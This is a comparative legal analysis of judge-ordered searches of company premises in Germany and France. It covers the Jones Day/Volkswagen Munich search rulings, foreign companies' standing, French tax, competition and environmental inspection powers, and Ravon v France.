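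The most useful figure would be the share of applications that judges refuse. The yearly statistics required by the Code of Criminal Procedure do not include it, because they cover telephone interception and other covert measures but not ordinary searches. Even a very low refusal rate could mean either that judges approve applications with little scrutiny or that prosecutors submit only strong ones because they expect careful review.

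There are reasons to suspect the first. Prosecutors commonly attach a draft of the order they want, so a judge can approve the search just by signing but has to explain a refusal. The BVerfG has had to tell lower courts that the order is "no mere formality". The orders from Langenfeld and Wuppertal had faults that a careful reader should have noticed, yet in both cases the reviewing regional court upheld them.

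But such rulings cannot show how common the problem is, because the Constitutional Court hears only cases in which somebody objected and kept objecting through the lower courts. Flawed orders that companies accepted and weak applications that judges sent back do not appear in the law reports.

### Which companies can invoke Article 13

As worded, Article 19(3) of the Basic Law gives basic rights only to domestic companies. The Constitutional Court decides whether a company is domestic by its seat, meaning the actual centre of its activity. If a company works in several countries, its seat is where its top management makes most of its decisions.

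An American group's German subsidiary is therefore domestic if its own managers run it from Germany. If its directors merely carry out instructions from California, its status is less certain, but it can point to an alternative wording of the test, based on where the fundamental decisions are turned into day-to-day management.

Since a 2011 ruling, BVerfGE 129, 78, companies from other EU countries can also rely on the Basic Law. The case concerned an Italian company that made furniture designed by Le Corbusier. The word "domestic" in Article 19(3) appears to exclude such a company, but the court extended the article beyond its wording because the EU treaties forbid member states to discriminate against each other's nationals. The company needs a sufficient connection with Germany, which a search of its German offices would presumably establish.

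American companies have no such treaty to rely on. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the court considered whether they could invoke the Basic Law in some other way.

### The search at Jones Day in Munich

In September 2015 Volkswagen, under criminal investigation in the United States for manipulating the emissions of its diesel cars, hired the American law firm Jones Day to find out what had happened, advise the company and represent it before the American authorities. The firm's lawyers, some from its Munich office, read documents from across the group and conducted more than 700 interviews with employees. In January 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty.

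The interviews now recorded who had known what, and Munich prosecutors wanted those records. They were interested in Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary that had developed the 3.0-litre engines in about 80,000 of the cars. Jones Day had already briefed them orally three times, with Volkswagen's agreement. On 1 March 2017 the prosecutors opened a fraud investigation against persons unknown, and on 6 March the Munich local court ordered a search of Jones Day's offices under section 103, which covers people who are not suspects.

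Officials carried out the search on 15 March. They took 185 folders from the lawyers' offices and from a room the firm had set aside for the case. They also took a large quantity of electronic data, some of which they downloaded from a server in Belgium.

The order contained a mistake. According to BVerfG's *Erfolglose Verfassungsbeschwerde eines Automobilherstellers gegen die Sicherstellung von Unterlagen und Daten* (2018), the local court believed that Audi's supervisory board had commissioned the inquiry at Audi, but Audi had only permitted it and had never hired the firm. The local court later said that the order covered the Audi papers regardless of who the client was, and the order remained valid. Such an error in a case of this size still raises doubts about how closely judges examine applications.

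The regional court rejected the appeals except on one point. In June 2017 it ordered the prosecutors to return the files from the Belgian server and destroy any copies. According to *Federal Constitutional Court draws formal limits*, by the law firm White & Case, the prosecutors should have formally asked Belgium for judicial assistance, even though they could open the files from Munich.

Volkswagen and Jones Day each lodged two complaints with the Constitutional Court, and three of the firm's lawyers lodged a fifth. On 25 July 2017 the court ordered the prosecutors to deposit the material under seal at the local court and not to use it. It renewed the order in January 2018, so the material stayed sealed for eleven months. On 27 June 2018 a panel of three judges turned down all five complaints. *Constitutional complaints relating to the search of a law firm* (Federal Constitutional Court,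 2018) summarises their reasons in English.

Jones Day's constitutional complaint against the search of one of its offices was inadmissible because the firm was foreign. It was a partnership under Ohio law with more than 2,500 lawyers in over 40 offices, three of them in Germany. The firm argued that asking for its seat made no sense because partners around the world ran it as equals and it had no head office in Ohio. But according to BVerfG's *Unzulässige Verfassungsbeschwerde einer international tätigen US-amerikanischen Rechtsanwaltskanzlei gegen die Durchsuchung eines Kanzleistandorts* (2018), it never said where its management made decisions. Only about 500 of its lawyers worked in Europe, and most of its offices were in the United States.

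Jones Day's best argument was a 2009 case in which another panel heard a complaint from an international law firm, a partnership under English law, after searches in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt. That panel treated the firm as domestic because the two offices were organisationally independent and were centres of its activity in Germany. Jones Day claimed that its Munich office was independent too. The court was not persuaded because, by Jones Day's own account, the managing partner supervised the partner in charge there. Jones Day's original complaints also had not explained whether the office could hire staff, set its own direction or control a budget. Even the powers of attorney came from the partner in charge of Germany, not the one in Munich.

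The panel did not decide whether the 2009 exception can ever help a company from outside the EU. An American company with a more independent branch, and better evidence of that independence, might still try to rely on it. Setting up a German subsidiary before any search would be safer.

Jones Day also relied on the 1954 German-American treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, which entitles American companies to the same treatment as German ones in certain matters, including intrusions into their premises. The court held that parliament had approved the treaty by ordinary statute, which ranks below the constitution and cannot amend it. It also found that relations with the United States did not resemble the close EU integration that had justified the 2011 extension. A treaty that only provides for equal treatment therefore does not give a foreign company basic rights in Germany.

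Volkswagen was a German company, but the officials searched its lawyers' offices, which it did not occupy. The search therefore did not directly intrude on Volkswagen's rights under Article 13, which protects whoever holds the space, even if the contents belong to somebody else. A developer whose models run on servers in another company's building faces the same obstacle.

Volkswagen did have a right to informational self-determination, the right to decide what happened to its data. The Constitutional Court derives this right from Article 2(1), the general freedom of action, and companies have it when the state's use of the information could endanger their business. Here, trade secrets might come out at a trial, or the company's reputation might suffer. But this right does not require a judge to decide first, and the state can restrict it more easily. The court found the restriction justified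 by the strength of the suspicion, the seriousness of the offences and the value of the interviews as evidence.

Volkswagen mainly objected that lawyers' files should be off limits. It could argue with some reason that companies will hesitate to investigate themselves if prosecutors may take the results. Section 97 of the Code of Criminal Procedure bars officials from seizing certain confidential papers, but the lower courts had read it as protecting only the relationship between a lawyer and a client who is accused in the same case. On that reading neither company was protected, because Volkswagen was under investigation in a separate case in Braunschweig over a different engine, and Audi was not the law firm's client. The Constitutional Court accepted this reading. It reasoned that if the protection covered every client, companies could place incriminating papers with their lawyers or hand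 over only a favourable selection. A company also does not gain the protection simply because it fears an investigation and takes legal advice.

The three lawyers had no Article 13 right of their own. The BVerfG's *Unzulässige Verfassungsbeschwerde von Rechtsanwälten einer international tätigen US-amerikanischen Anwaltskanzlei* (2018) holds that in an office, Article 13 normally protects the owner of the business. Two of the lawyers were employees. The third was a partner, but partners can invoke the right only together. The result might have differed if the lawyers had shown that they used their rooms as a personal retreat.

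Together, the decisions mean that nobody could invoke Article 13 against the search of an office in Munich. Each rule on standing is defensible, but their combined effect is awkward, particularly as the search concerned a third party who was not under suspicion. In the court's defence, a judge had ordered the search beforehand and a regional court had reviewed it, so those affected had a remedy, though not constitutional review.

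### What an American company can still invoke

Ordinary statutes still protect American companies. Section 105 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires a judge's order regardless of where a company comes from, and section 59b of the Competition Act makes no distinction either. Jones Day won back its Belgian data through an ordinary complaint to the regional court. But parliament can change these statutes, and if it let officials search foreign companies without a judge's order, an American company could not challenge the change under Article 13.

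A foreign company can complain to the Constitutional Court about the conduct of the proceedings. It can invoke the right to the judge designated by law (Article 101 of the Basic Law) and the right to a hearing in court (Article 103), because these rights protect anyone who takes part in a case.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone within a member state's jurisdiction, so an American company with an office in Munich can invoke Article 8 just as a German one can. German courts apply the Convention as a federal statute, so like the 1954 treaty it ranks below the Basic Law. Unlike the treaty, it has its own court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The company can apply there within four months of exhausting its German remedies. The court can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot quash the search order, and its judgment may come years after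 officials have read the files.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applies when the German authorities are implementing EU law, for example when the Federal Cartel Office enforces the EU's competition rules, but not in a purely German investigation. It guarantees everyone respect for their home and communications in Article 7 and an effective remedy in Article 47. These rights do not depend on where a company has its seat. Even in its restrictive *Hoechst* ruling, the Court of Justice recognised a general principle of European law that protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention.

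An American group can also act through a subsidiary elsewhere in the EU. If an Irish subsidiary really manages itself from Dublin and occupies the German office that officials search, it can rely on Article 13 under the 2011 ruling, though its parent in California cannot.

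## France: when the liberties judge must authorise a visit

The French constitution has no provision like Article 13(2) of the Basic Law, so the rule that a judge must order a search came mostly from tax law. The Constitutional Council worked out what the judge has to do in two rulings on tax searches in 1983 and 1984, and later statutes on competition, data protection and the environment use variations of the same procedure.

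### The tax searches of 1983 and 1984

Article 89 of the finance bill for 1984 let specially authorised tax officials search premises and seize documents. It already required the president of the local court, or an investigating judge standing in, to authorise the operation and a police officer to assist. Opposition members of both houses took the bill to the Constitutional Council before it came into force.

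According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 83-164 DC du 29 décembre 1983* (1983), the government was right in principle. Article 13 of the Declaration requires everyone to contribute to public expenses, and the Council inferred that individual freedoms can neither excuse tax fraud nor prevent its punishment. But Article 66 made the judiciary responsible for protecting the home, and a judge's signature alone did not satisfy it. The Council found four faults in the bill:

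- It did not define the "infractions" that officials could investigate, so the reach of the power was unclear.
- It did not expressly require the judge to check whether the particular application was well founded.
- It gave the judge no stated role once the search had begun.
- It required a special authorisation for places used only as homes. Officials could have argued that a general authorisation was enough for all other premises.

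The last fault matters most to companies, because a general authorisation might have covered any number of offices and warehouses. Because the Council objected, tax officials needed a specific order for business premises too.

Parliament rewrote the power as Article L. 16 B of the tax procedure code (*livre des procédures fiscales*), and the Council upheld it on 29 December 1984, a year after the first ruling. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-980 QPC du 11 mars 2022* (2022) explains that the new version passed because parliament had defined the breaches precisely, and because the judge now had to assess the need for each visit and could monitor it, settle disputes and stop it at any time. In 1989 the Council approved an amendment that required the judge to state the facts and legal grounds behind the presumption of fraud.

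The Constitutional Council also struck down a 2013 provision that would have let tax officials support their search applications with information of any origin. It objected that a judge could then have authorised a search based on illegally obtained evidence.

### Why the judge became one safeguard among several

When the Council protected the home under Article 66, other safeguards could hardly make up for a statute's failure to involve a judge. Since 1999 the Council has relied on Article 2 of the Declaration, which, unlike Article 66, does not name a guardian of liberty. Parliament must reconcile that liberty with other aims, such as public order or the fight against tax fraud, and the Council reviews the balance. Outside criminal investigations, a judge's prior authorisation is one of the factors the Council weighs.

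In February 2016, in one of its rulings on terrorism, the Constitutional Council struck down the emergency power to copy data. Parliament then passed a new version, which still let officials search and copy data without a judge's prior order but required a judge's permission before they could use it. The judge could not release anything unconnected with the threat. The Council upheld the new version in December 2016.

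In 2018 the Council reviewed and upheld the permanent powers that replaced the emergency ones. Under these powers, the liberties judge must approve both the visit and the later use of the data. The Council also relied on other safeguards: the occupant or two independent witnesses must be present, the occupant may call a lawyer, and the offices of lawyers, judges and journalists may not be visited.

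A year later it struck down a power that let police enter a home to enforce a prosecutor's order to appear. It relied on both the breadth of the power and the lack of a judge's authorisation, so the ruling does not settle whether a narrower power would need such authorisation.

For a company, this method makes French constitutional law less predictable than German law. A lawyer has to estimate how the Council would weigh the purpose, the hours, the type of premises and the use of force. In practice, most statutes follow one of three models:

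| Type of visit | Example | When the judge is involved | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to business premises | Commercial Code, Article L. 450-3 | Not at all, if nobody lives there | Officials cannot use force, but the company risks a penalty |
| Inspection that the company may refuse | Data protection, environmental inspections | After a refusal | The authority asks the liberties judge for an order |
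| Search and seizure | Tax procedure code, Article L. 16 B; Commercial Code, Article L. 450-4 | Before the visit | Officials may go ahead |

### Entering without a judge

Entry without a judge's authorisation is based on the Council's January 1988 ruling on stock-exchange investigators, who could enter premises but not search them (87-240 DC). Article L. 450-3 of the Commercial Code gives competition officials a similar power. They may enter business premises between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and at other times if the premises are open to the public or if work such as production or storage is under way. They may ask for books, invoices and other professional documents and copy them. If someone also lives on the premises and objects, the officials need the liberties judge's authorisation.

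In 2016 the Council upheld the power to demand documents under this article, again because officials could not take them by force. Obstructing competition officials is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 300,000 euros. These maximums are far higher than those for refusing documents to environmental inspectors, and a manager without a lawyer present is unlikely to feel free to refuse.

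The Council went further in a case about a deer farm. Its owner had obstructed environmental inspectors in April 2019 and threatened to kill one, and a criminal court convicted him. He argued that the inspectors' powers were unconstitutional, partly because inspectors could look for offences without a judge's permission or any sign of an offence.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1044 QPC du 13 avril 2023* (2023) rejects both arguments. Inspectors investigating environmental offences may enter factories, warehouses and other professional premises between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m., or later if work is going on. They must first tell the public prosecutor, who can forbid the visit. The Council considered that veto, the limits on hours and the inspectors' special accreditation to be enough.

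However, a French prosecutor answers to the minister of justice and is not an independent judge. A German court would probably have required a judge's order for such a visit, as the house painter's case suggests.

The environmental code allows inspectors investigating offences to "seize" documents of any kind, including data, but the Conseil constitutionnel read this to mean that they may copy or seize only what the company hands over voluntarily. An inspector at a data centre may therefore ask for the generator logs and take them if the manager provides them. If the manager refuses, the inspector cannot search the filing system for them, although the manager may face prosecution.

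### When a company may refuse

In the 2000s, France's data protection authority, the CNIL (*Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés*), could already enter business premises without a judge's order. If the person in charge objected, the CNIL needed a judge's authorisation. But the statute did not require CNIL inspectors to tell anyone about the right to object.

The CNIL inspected the company Inter Confort and later fined it over its telephone marketing. On 6 November 2009 the Conseil d'État annulled the fine, relying on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The CNIL's inspectors had wide powers and came without a judge's prior approval, so the court reasoned that the intrusion was proportionate only if the company could really object, which required knowing that it had the right to do so.

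Since Parliament changed the law in March 2011, inspectors have had to tell the person in charge of private business premises about the right to object. If that person objects, the visit can take place only once the liberties judge has authorised it. The CNIL can also seek the judge's authorisation first, without warning the company, if the matter is urgent, the facts are serious or someone might destroy or hide documents. In that case the company has no right to object.

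A company that objects to a CNIL visit commits no offence, unlike one that turns away competition officials. The penalty for resisting a visit applies only once a judge has authorised it. Objecting also gives the company more time, which is presumably why the CNIL can ask the judge for authorisation first.

Ordinary environmental inspections work similarly. Inspectors may enter premises with regulated activities from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and at other hours if the premises are open to the public or operations are in progress. The code's list of operations includes "use", so it probably covers a server hall that runs unstaffed all night, at least if the hall's generators or cooling plant need an environmental permit. It is unclear whether the German formula covers such a hall.

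If the company refuses entry, the liberties judge may authorise the visit. According to the Conseil constitutionnel, the order must name the address, the officials and the permitted hours. The judge can go to the premises during the visit and stop it. In December 2022 the Cour de cassation refused to refer a challenge to this procedure to the Conseil constitutionnel, because it thought the procedure sufficiently protected the rights of the defence.

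#### Land behind a fence

An owner's right to refuse entry to inspectors depends on the type of place. Until 2023 the environmental code put "enclosed spaces" in the same category as buildings, so an owner could refuse entry to both. A law of February 2023 against the fencing of forests and other natural areas removed enclosed spaces from that category, and the version of the article quoted by the Conseil constitutionnel (2024) lists only premises there. Inspectors may now enter enclosures at any time, as they may open fields and woods, and the owner cannot refuse.

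Forest owners challenged the new wording. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2024-1109 QPC du 18 octobre 2024* (2024) describes the history behind their case. An 1844 hunting law had exempted enclosed land next to a house from the ordinary hunting rules, and one of the main arguments for the exemption was the inviolability of the home. A contemporary commentator asked whether such an enclosure was anything other than the home itself.

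In October 2024 the Council upheld access to enclosures, subject to a reservation of interpretation, a binding condition on how officials and courts read the provision. The law was about hunting estates, but the wording is general. If a company keeps transformers and diesel tanks in a fenced yard, an inspector can probably enter the yard without permission, but would still need consent or an order to enter the building next to it.

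#### What the judge checks after a refusal

It is less clear what the judge should examine when the occupant's refusal is the only reason for the application. *Rapport de M. Brillet, conseiller* (Brillet, 2024), a reporting judge's paper for the Cour de cassation, describes a dispute on this point. The company BT Home owned land and a house near the Mediterranean coast. The town suspected unauthorised building work and asked to inspect, but the company's lawyer refused twice. The town applied to the liberties judge in Grasse on 23 November 2022, and the judge signed the order the same day.

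BT Home argued that the judge's role under the planning code was purely formal. The code lets officials check compliance with any planning rule for up to six years after the work ends, and the judge only has to note that they were refused entry. In a tax or competition case, by contrast, the authority must show facts that point to a particular breach.

A judge who has no test to apply will seldom find a reason to refuse. But inspections without suspicion cannot work if the authority must first prove suspicion, because inspectors also need to check companies that obey the rules. The judge can still limit the hours and the number of officials, and can reject an application for premises that the statute does not cover. BT Home also had a stronger case than most companies because the property included a dwelling.

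### An order under Article L. 16 B, step by step

Suppose an AI company's Paris office officially does marketing, while its French customers sign contracts with a subsidiary in Dublin. The tax authority wants to search the office because it believes the Paris staff actually negotiate and conclude the contracts, which would mean the company should have kept accounts and paid tax in France.

**The application.** The authority applies to the liberties judge of the court for the district where the office is. There must be grounds to presume that a taxpayer is evading tax on income or profits, or a turnover tax such as VAT, in one of three ways:

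- buying or selling without invoices;
- using or issuing invoices for transactions that never took place;
- knowingly leaving entries out of compulsory accounts, or making false ones.

In the example, the authority would rely on the missing accounts, and it does not have to be planning a prosecution. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2022-1031 QPC du 19 janvier 2023* (2023) notes that the conduct may also lead to tax penalties, which the administrative courts review.

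The judge must check against the specific facts that the application is well founded, and that it contains all the information the authority has that could justify the visit. For the Paris office, this information might include job descriptions that mention closing deals, or statements from customers that they never dealt with anyone in Dublin. The judge must also be satisfied that the place to be searched is likely to contain relevant documents. The place need not belong to the suspected taxpayer, so officials can search the office of an accountant or business partner.

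The judge needs only a presumption of fraud, which is well short of proof, and the Cour de cassation does not let judges demand more. The judge does not decide whether the tax is due or whether a search is the best way to proceed. The tax authority need not have asked for the documents first, and the fraud need not be among the most serious. An appeal judge overturned orders that the authority had obtained against companies in the luxury group LVMH. The CNB, the national bar council, reports that the Cour de cassation disagreed because the appeal judge had added a condition that is not in the article.

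German judges have more discretion at this stage because they must assess whether a search is proportionate to the strength of the suspicion. The French court has reviewed proportionality mainly at a later stage, when a company complains that officials took documents unconnected with the inquiry.

The judge must give written reasons in the order, setting out the facts and legal grounds that support the presumption. The order must also state the address to be visited and the name and rank of the official who obtained it, and authorise officials to collect explanations from the people present. It must tell the company that it may call a lawyer and how it can appeal. Officials do not have to wait for the lawyer to arrive.

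Tax officials may start the visit between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. and must hand the occupant a full copy of the order. The occupant or a representative must be present. A police officer attends, keeps the judge informed and must ensure that officials respect professional secrecy. Only the tax officials, the police officer and the occupant or representative may read documents before officials seize them. Officials may question only staff who consent.

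The judge remains in charge throughout and can give instructions, come to the office or end the visit. Officials can also ask the judge for permission to go to another site at once, for example if they find a lease in a Paris office for a storage unit that holds more records. In urgent cases the judge can give permission by any means, so a telephone call may be enough.

If the company will not let officials read what is on a laptop or server, for example by withholding a password, they may copy the device and seal it. The officials have fifteen days from the visit to gain access, read the contents and return the device, and the judge can extend this period.

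Officials write a report on the spot and attach an inventory of what they have seized. The originals of the report and inventory go to the judge, and the occupant and the suspected taxpayer each get a copy. The authority cannot use the information against the taxpayer until it has returned the seized documents or copies of them.

Article L. 450-4 of the Commercial Code sets up a similar procedure for competition cases. The judge must check that the application is well founded, and then supervises the visit. If officials want to catch a breach in progress, the application need only contain the indications that led them to presume it.

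A French order provides for closer supervision during the search than an order issued by a German local court under section 102. The German judge usually has no further role after signing the order. The French judge can intervene during the search, but how often French judges do so is a separate question.

### Data stored somewhere else

Officials who search an office often want files stored elsewhere. Courts in Paris began to allow them to seize any electronic document they could open from the premises, including in a 2012 dispute with Google. Parliament wrote this rule into Article L. 16 B at the end of that year. The article now covers documents "accessible or available" from the place searched, including those on servers abroad.

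In January 2021 a judge in Lyon authorised tax searches at premises linked to a group of companies. The group argued that the wording allowed officials to take data from places no judge had authorised them to enter, including data belonging to people outside the case. It compared opening a remote server to entering another building.

The Conseil constitutionnel rejected the comparison in March 2022. It reviewed the provision only under the right to privacy and did not treat access to a remote server as an intrusion into the place where the server is located. It found the power justified because Parliament was adapting tax enforcement to remote storage, officials could take third parties' documents only if they related to the suspected fraud, and the liberties judge controlled the whole operation.

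Seized documents can be loosely linked to the suspected fraud. In October 2021 the Cour de cassation ruled that officials may seize documents of anyone who does business with the suspect, as long as the documents are at least partly useful as evidence. A cloud provider's contract with the suspected company could qualify, as could emails in which an investor discusses the company's revenue.

For a company with few files in France, the order authorising a search of its French office matters more than the location of its servers. If an engineer in Paris can open training records stored in Oregon, a search of the Paris office can cover those records, provided they relate to the suspected fraud. A company can reduce this exposure by limiting what its French staff can open, but doing so on the morning of the search risks a charge of obstruction.

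In the Volkswagen affair, a regional court made the Munich prosecutors return files they had downloaded from Belgium. The group in the Lyon case likewise complained that officials could ignore France's treaty obligations when they took data from foreign servers. The Cour de cassation did not refer that question to the Constitutional Council, since a conflict with a treaty is not a conflict with the constitution. An ordinary court would have to decide it, so the Council's ruling does not show that every such seizure is lawful under international law.

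### Do judges read what they sign?

The tax authority usually attaches a draft order to its application, much as German prosecutors do. In June 2011 a judge in Montargis authorised a search at an address in Briare. The suspected taxpayer, an Irish company called Pegasus Farms Ltd, appealed, and the first president of the court of appeal in Orléans compared the papers.

The first president found that the judge had not changed anything in the authority's draft order. The order even contained paragraphs about a different search, in the district of a court in Normandy, so he wondered whether the judge had read it. He reasoned that a judge who copies out one party's arguments has at least read them, but that nobody could tell whether this judge had done more than sign. He annulled the order and the search.

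The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt no 526 F-P+B* (2013) overturned his decision and sent the case to another court of appeal. The tax authority had argued that a judge who hears only one side and agrees with it has no reason to reword that side's conclusion. The court presumes that the reasons in an order are those of the judge who signed it, and held that this presumption does not compromise the judge's independence or impartiality.

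A good draft saves time, and an original text would not prove careful thought. But the Orléans judge had better evidence than identical wording. The draft included paragraphs about a search in another district, a mistake that a reader would be expected to notice. The presumption kept him from concluding that the authorising judge had not read the draft carefully. After this ruling, a company gains little by showing that the judge copied the draft. It has to show on appeal, after officials have seen its documents, that the facts in the application did not support a presumption of fraud.

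What the judge does not see may matter more than who drafts the order. The authority must submit the information that could justify the visit, but it is not clearly required to submit information against it, and the company is not there to supply any. When parliament revised the article in 2008, a deputy named Forissier proposed in *Amendement n° 281* that the judge also see the evidence in the taxpayer's favour, and that the authority prove it held its documents lawfully. The Council's 2022 account of the judge's duties still mentions only information that could justify the visit.

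#### What judges report

In Revue Justice Actualités' *Le juge des libertés et de la détention et ses nouvelles attributions* (2023), a volume from the national school for judges (ENM), Hervé Machi reports the accusation that liberties judges merely register prosecutors' requests. Machi coordinates the liberties judges in Créteil and had done the job for eight years. Refusals are said to be extremely rare because nobody wants to hamper an investigation. These criticisms concern criminal inquiries, but the same judges also handle tax searches.

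A law of December 2021 requires a liberties judge to approve a search of a lawyer's office and a magistrate to carry it out. Tax cases have no prosecutor or investigating judge, so the ministries concluded that a second liberties judge must carry out the search and a third must rule on any objections. All three work in the same department. Frédéric Nguyen, a liberties judge in Paris who writes about these searches, doubts that this arrangement is impartial and points out that liberties judges have no investigative powers.

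In a 1990s answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government defended the system, maintaining that judges must check thoroughly before a tax search and that they actually do so. It relied on rulings of the Cour de cassation, which are good evidence of what judges must do but weaker evidence of what they do in practice.

There seem to be no published figures on how many applications for tax or competition searches judges refuse. In other kinds of cases, liberties judges do rule against the state, sometimes often. Rome (2012), in *Le juge des libertés et de la détention*, reports figures from Pontoise, near Paris, where Isabelle Rome had been a liberties judge. Judges there annulled the procedure in 35% of cases about the detention of foreigners and ended compulsory hospital treatment in 5 to 6% of cases about such treatment.

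But in those cases the person concerned or a lawyer can normally speak to the judge, and somebody has an interest in pointing out mistakes. A judge who receives a search application hears only the authority. I expect that difference to matter more than the judge's character. It is hard to remove, because a company that knew about the application could delete its files.

### Companies from abroad

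A company's nationality matters much less in France than in Germany. The Declaration of 1789 has no counterpart to Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, and any party to a French court case can raise a priority constitutional question.

Foreign companies have challenged French search powers and search orders. Wesgate Charters Ltd brought the case in which the Conseil constitutionnel struck down customs officials' power to board ships. Webtel-GSM LLC, whose name indicates an American type of company, was among the applicants in the tax search case, Conseil constitutionnel (2010). The Conseil considered the merits of that challenge and upheld Article L. 16 B. In the ordinary courts, a Luxembourg company was among those that challenged search orders before the Cour de cassation (2017), and the courts heard Pegasus Farms' complaint although its seat was in Dublin.

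These cases are evidence of practice, but the Council has not laid down a general rule that foreign companies' premises have the same protection as those of French companies, and a government lawyer could still contest this. There is also some doubt about which right a company relies on. In 2016 the Cour de cassation held that under the civil code only human beings have a private life, although companies have a right to protection of their premises and correspondence. In 2022 the Council reviewed the seizure of companies' data under the constitutional right to privacy without discussing whether companies have that right.

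Jones Day, which could not invoke the Basic Law after the search in Munich, could probably have challenged the underlying statute through a court in Paris.

A foreign seat can still affect how a company comes under suspicion. Tax officials often use Article L. 16 B where a company is registered abroad but appears to run its business from France, as in the invented example of the Paris office. The presumption is then based on where the company's people work and who makes its decisions.

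## France: Ravon v France and the right to challenge a search

Before 2008, a company in France that thought a tax search was unlawful often had no court in which to challenge it once the officials had left. Jean-Maurice Ravon, a businessman from Marseille, contested this before the European Court of Human Rights and won. The French parliament then gave companies two separate challenges before the first president of the court of appeal, and later rulings and statutes extended the right to challenge a search to other kinds of search.

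### The searches of July 2000

On 3 July 2000 the tax authority applied to the presidents of the courts in Marseille and Paris for search orders under Article L. 16 B of the tax procedure code. It suspected two companies that Ravon controlled, TMR International Consultant and a property company named after its Paris address, 66 rue du Cherche-Midi, of evading corporation tax and VAT. Both presidents signed the orders that day. On 4 July officials searched the companies' premises and Ravon's homes in both cities, and took documents.

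The Cour européenne des droits de l'homme's *Affaire Ravon et autres c. France* (2008) describes how Ravon and the companies asked both presidents to annul the searches because of irregularities. The Paris president declared the request inadmissible in February 2001. He said the companies could have raised any objection during the search, when he was in contact with the police at least by telephone. The Marseille president considered the request but rejected it in April 2001. In December 2002 the Cour de cassation upheld the Paris decision and quashed the Marseille one, because the Marseille president should not have considered the request either.

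The court reasoned that the authorising judge's task ended with the search. It had held the opposite in 1988 but reversed its position in November 1999, in cases under a similar statute. From then on, only a court hearing a later tax dispute or prosecution based on the seized documents could consider a complaint about the search.

No such case followed. The tax authority examined TMR's accounts and Ravon's personal taxes but demanded nothing from either, and it never audited the property company. Because it found nothing to pursue, they had no proceedings in which to contest the search.

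### Why a judge's signature was not enough

The French government argued that Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair trial, did not apply, because the Strasbourg court had held in 2001 that tax disputes fall outside it. The court replied that this dispute was about respect for the home, which is a civil right, and not about how much tax anyone owed.

The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6 entitles a person whose premises officials search to have a court review the decision to search, and the measures taken under it, on both the facts and the law. If that court finds an irregularity, it must be able to prevent the search or, if the search has already taken place, provide appropriate redress.

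The French remedies failed this test for different reasons. The Cour de cassation reviews only points of law, so it could not examine whether the facts supported a presumption of fraud. The judge who signed the order could examine them, but Ravon did not know about the application and could not be heard. In *Keslassy v France* (2002), the Strasbourg court had accepted that an authorising judge's involvement helps to protect the home under Article 8. But even a careful review by that judge is not a fair hearing under Article 6 when one side is absent.

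The court considered the possibility of contacting the judge during the search more theoretical than real. Officials had no duty to mention it and did not do so. The orders did not give the judges' contact details, and the statute did not provide for a lawyer or any contact with the outside world. Officials could search in the occupant's absence if two witnesses attended. If the company did reach the judge, he could stop the search, but his review would not be independent because he had signed the order himself.

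The government also suggested suing for damages. By its own account, such claims compensate people for damage officials cause during a search, so they would not have produced a ruling on whether the search was lawful. On 21 February 2008 the court found that France had violated Article 6. It awarded Ravon 5,000 of the 80,000 euros he had sought for non-material damage, and held that the finding itself was sufficient redress for the companies.

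Ravon had also complained that the tax authority had written both orders. The Paris and Marseille texts had the same wording, typography and spelling mistakes, and the judges had signed them on the day they received 240 pages of supporting documents. The court rejected this complaint because he had first raised it in April 2006, long after the deadline. *Ravon* therefore does not settle whether a judge who signs the authority's draft has really made a decision. The Cour de cassation could still presume in 2013, in the Pegasus Farms case, that the reasons were the judge's own.

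### The two challenges created in 2008

Within six months, parliament changed the rules for tax and customs searches through Article 164 of the law of 4 August 2008 on modernising the economy. On 13 November 2008 the government did the same for competition searches by ordinance, which lets it change statutes with parliament's authorisation.

Under both reforms, a company can appeal against the order and complain about how officials carried out the search. The first president of the court of appeal, or a judge standing in, hears both.

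| | Appeal against the order | Complaint about the search |
|---|---|---|
| What the company argues | The judge should not have authorised the search | Officials broke the rules or took things the order did not cover |
| Deadline in tax cases | 15 days after receiving the order | 15 days after receiving the report or inventory |
| Deadline in competition cases | 10 days after receiving the order | 10 days after receiving the report and inventory |

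The invented AI company's Paris staff are suspected of concluding contracts for a Dublin subsidiary. The company could appeal against the order by arguing that the job descriptions and customer statements in the authority's file do not support a presumption of fraud. Even if it accepted the order, it could bring a complaint about the search on the ground that officials copied engineers' messages that had nothing to do with sales.

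The first president, who did not authorise the search, hears both sides and can examine the facts. This addresses the main defects the court found in *Ravon*. The losing side can then appeal to the Cour de cassation on points of law.

Neither challenge suspends the search. The company normally first sees the order when officials arrive, so it can rarely file a challenge before the search is over.

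#### Searches that were already over

Article 164 also gave a right of appeal to people the tax authority had searched under the old rules. The authority had to inform them of this right, and they then had two months to use it. If the authority did not inform them, no deadline applied. They could appeal even if the Cour de cassation had already upheld the search order.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire de décision n° 2010-19/27 QPC* (2010) explains that, after *Ravon*, taxpayers in dispute with the authority could hope that a court would annul the whole procedure against them because they had been unable to appeal. Parliament gave them a right of appeal so that the judgment would not become an amnesty for people suspected of tax fraud.

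This was a reasonable solution, since the Strasbourg court had objected to the lack of a review and had not held that every old search was unlawful. But for some searches the appeal came years late, and a first president examining an old file may find it hard to establish what officials did during the search.

### How the courts tested the reform

The Cour de cassation held in December 2009 that the new tax procedure was compatible with Article 6. In July 2010 the Constitutional Council upheld it under the French constitution, in response to questions raised by a married couple and by several companies and individuals.

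The applicants objected, among other things, that the order did not have to include instructions for reaching the judge during the search, one of the defects noted in *Ravon*. The Council observed that the company receives the order, which includes notice of its right to appeal and the deadline. That information helps the company seek review afterwards, but is little help if it wants the judge to step in while officials are still there.

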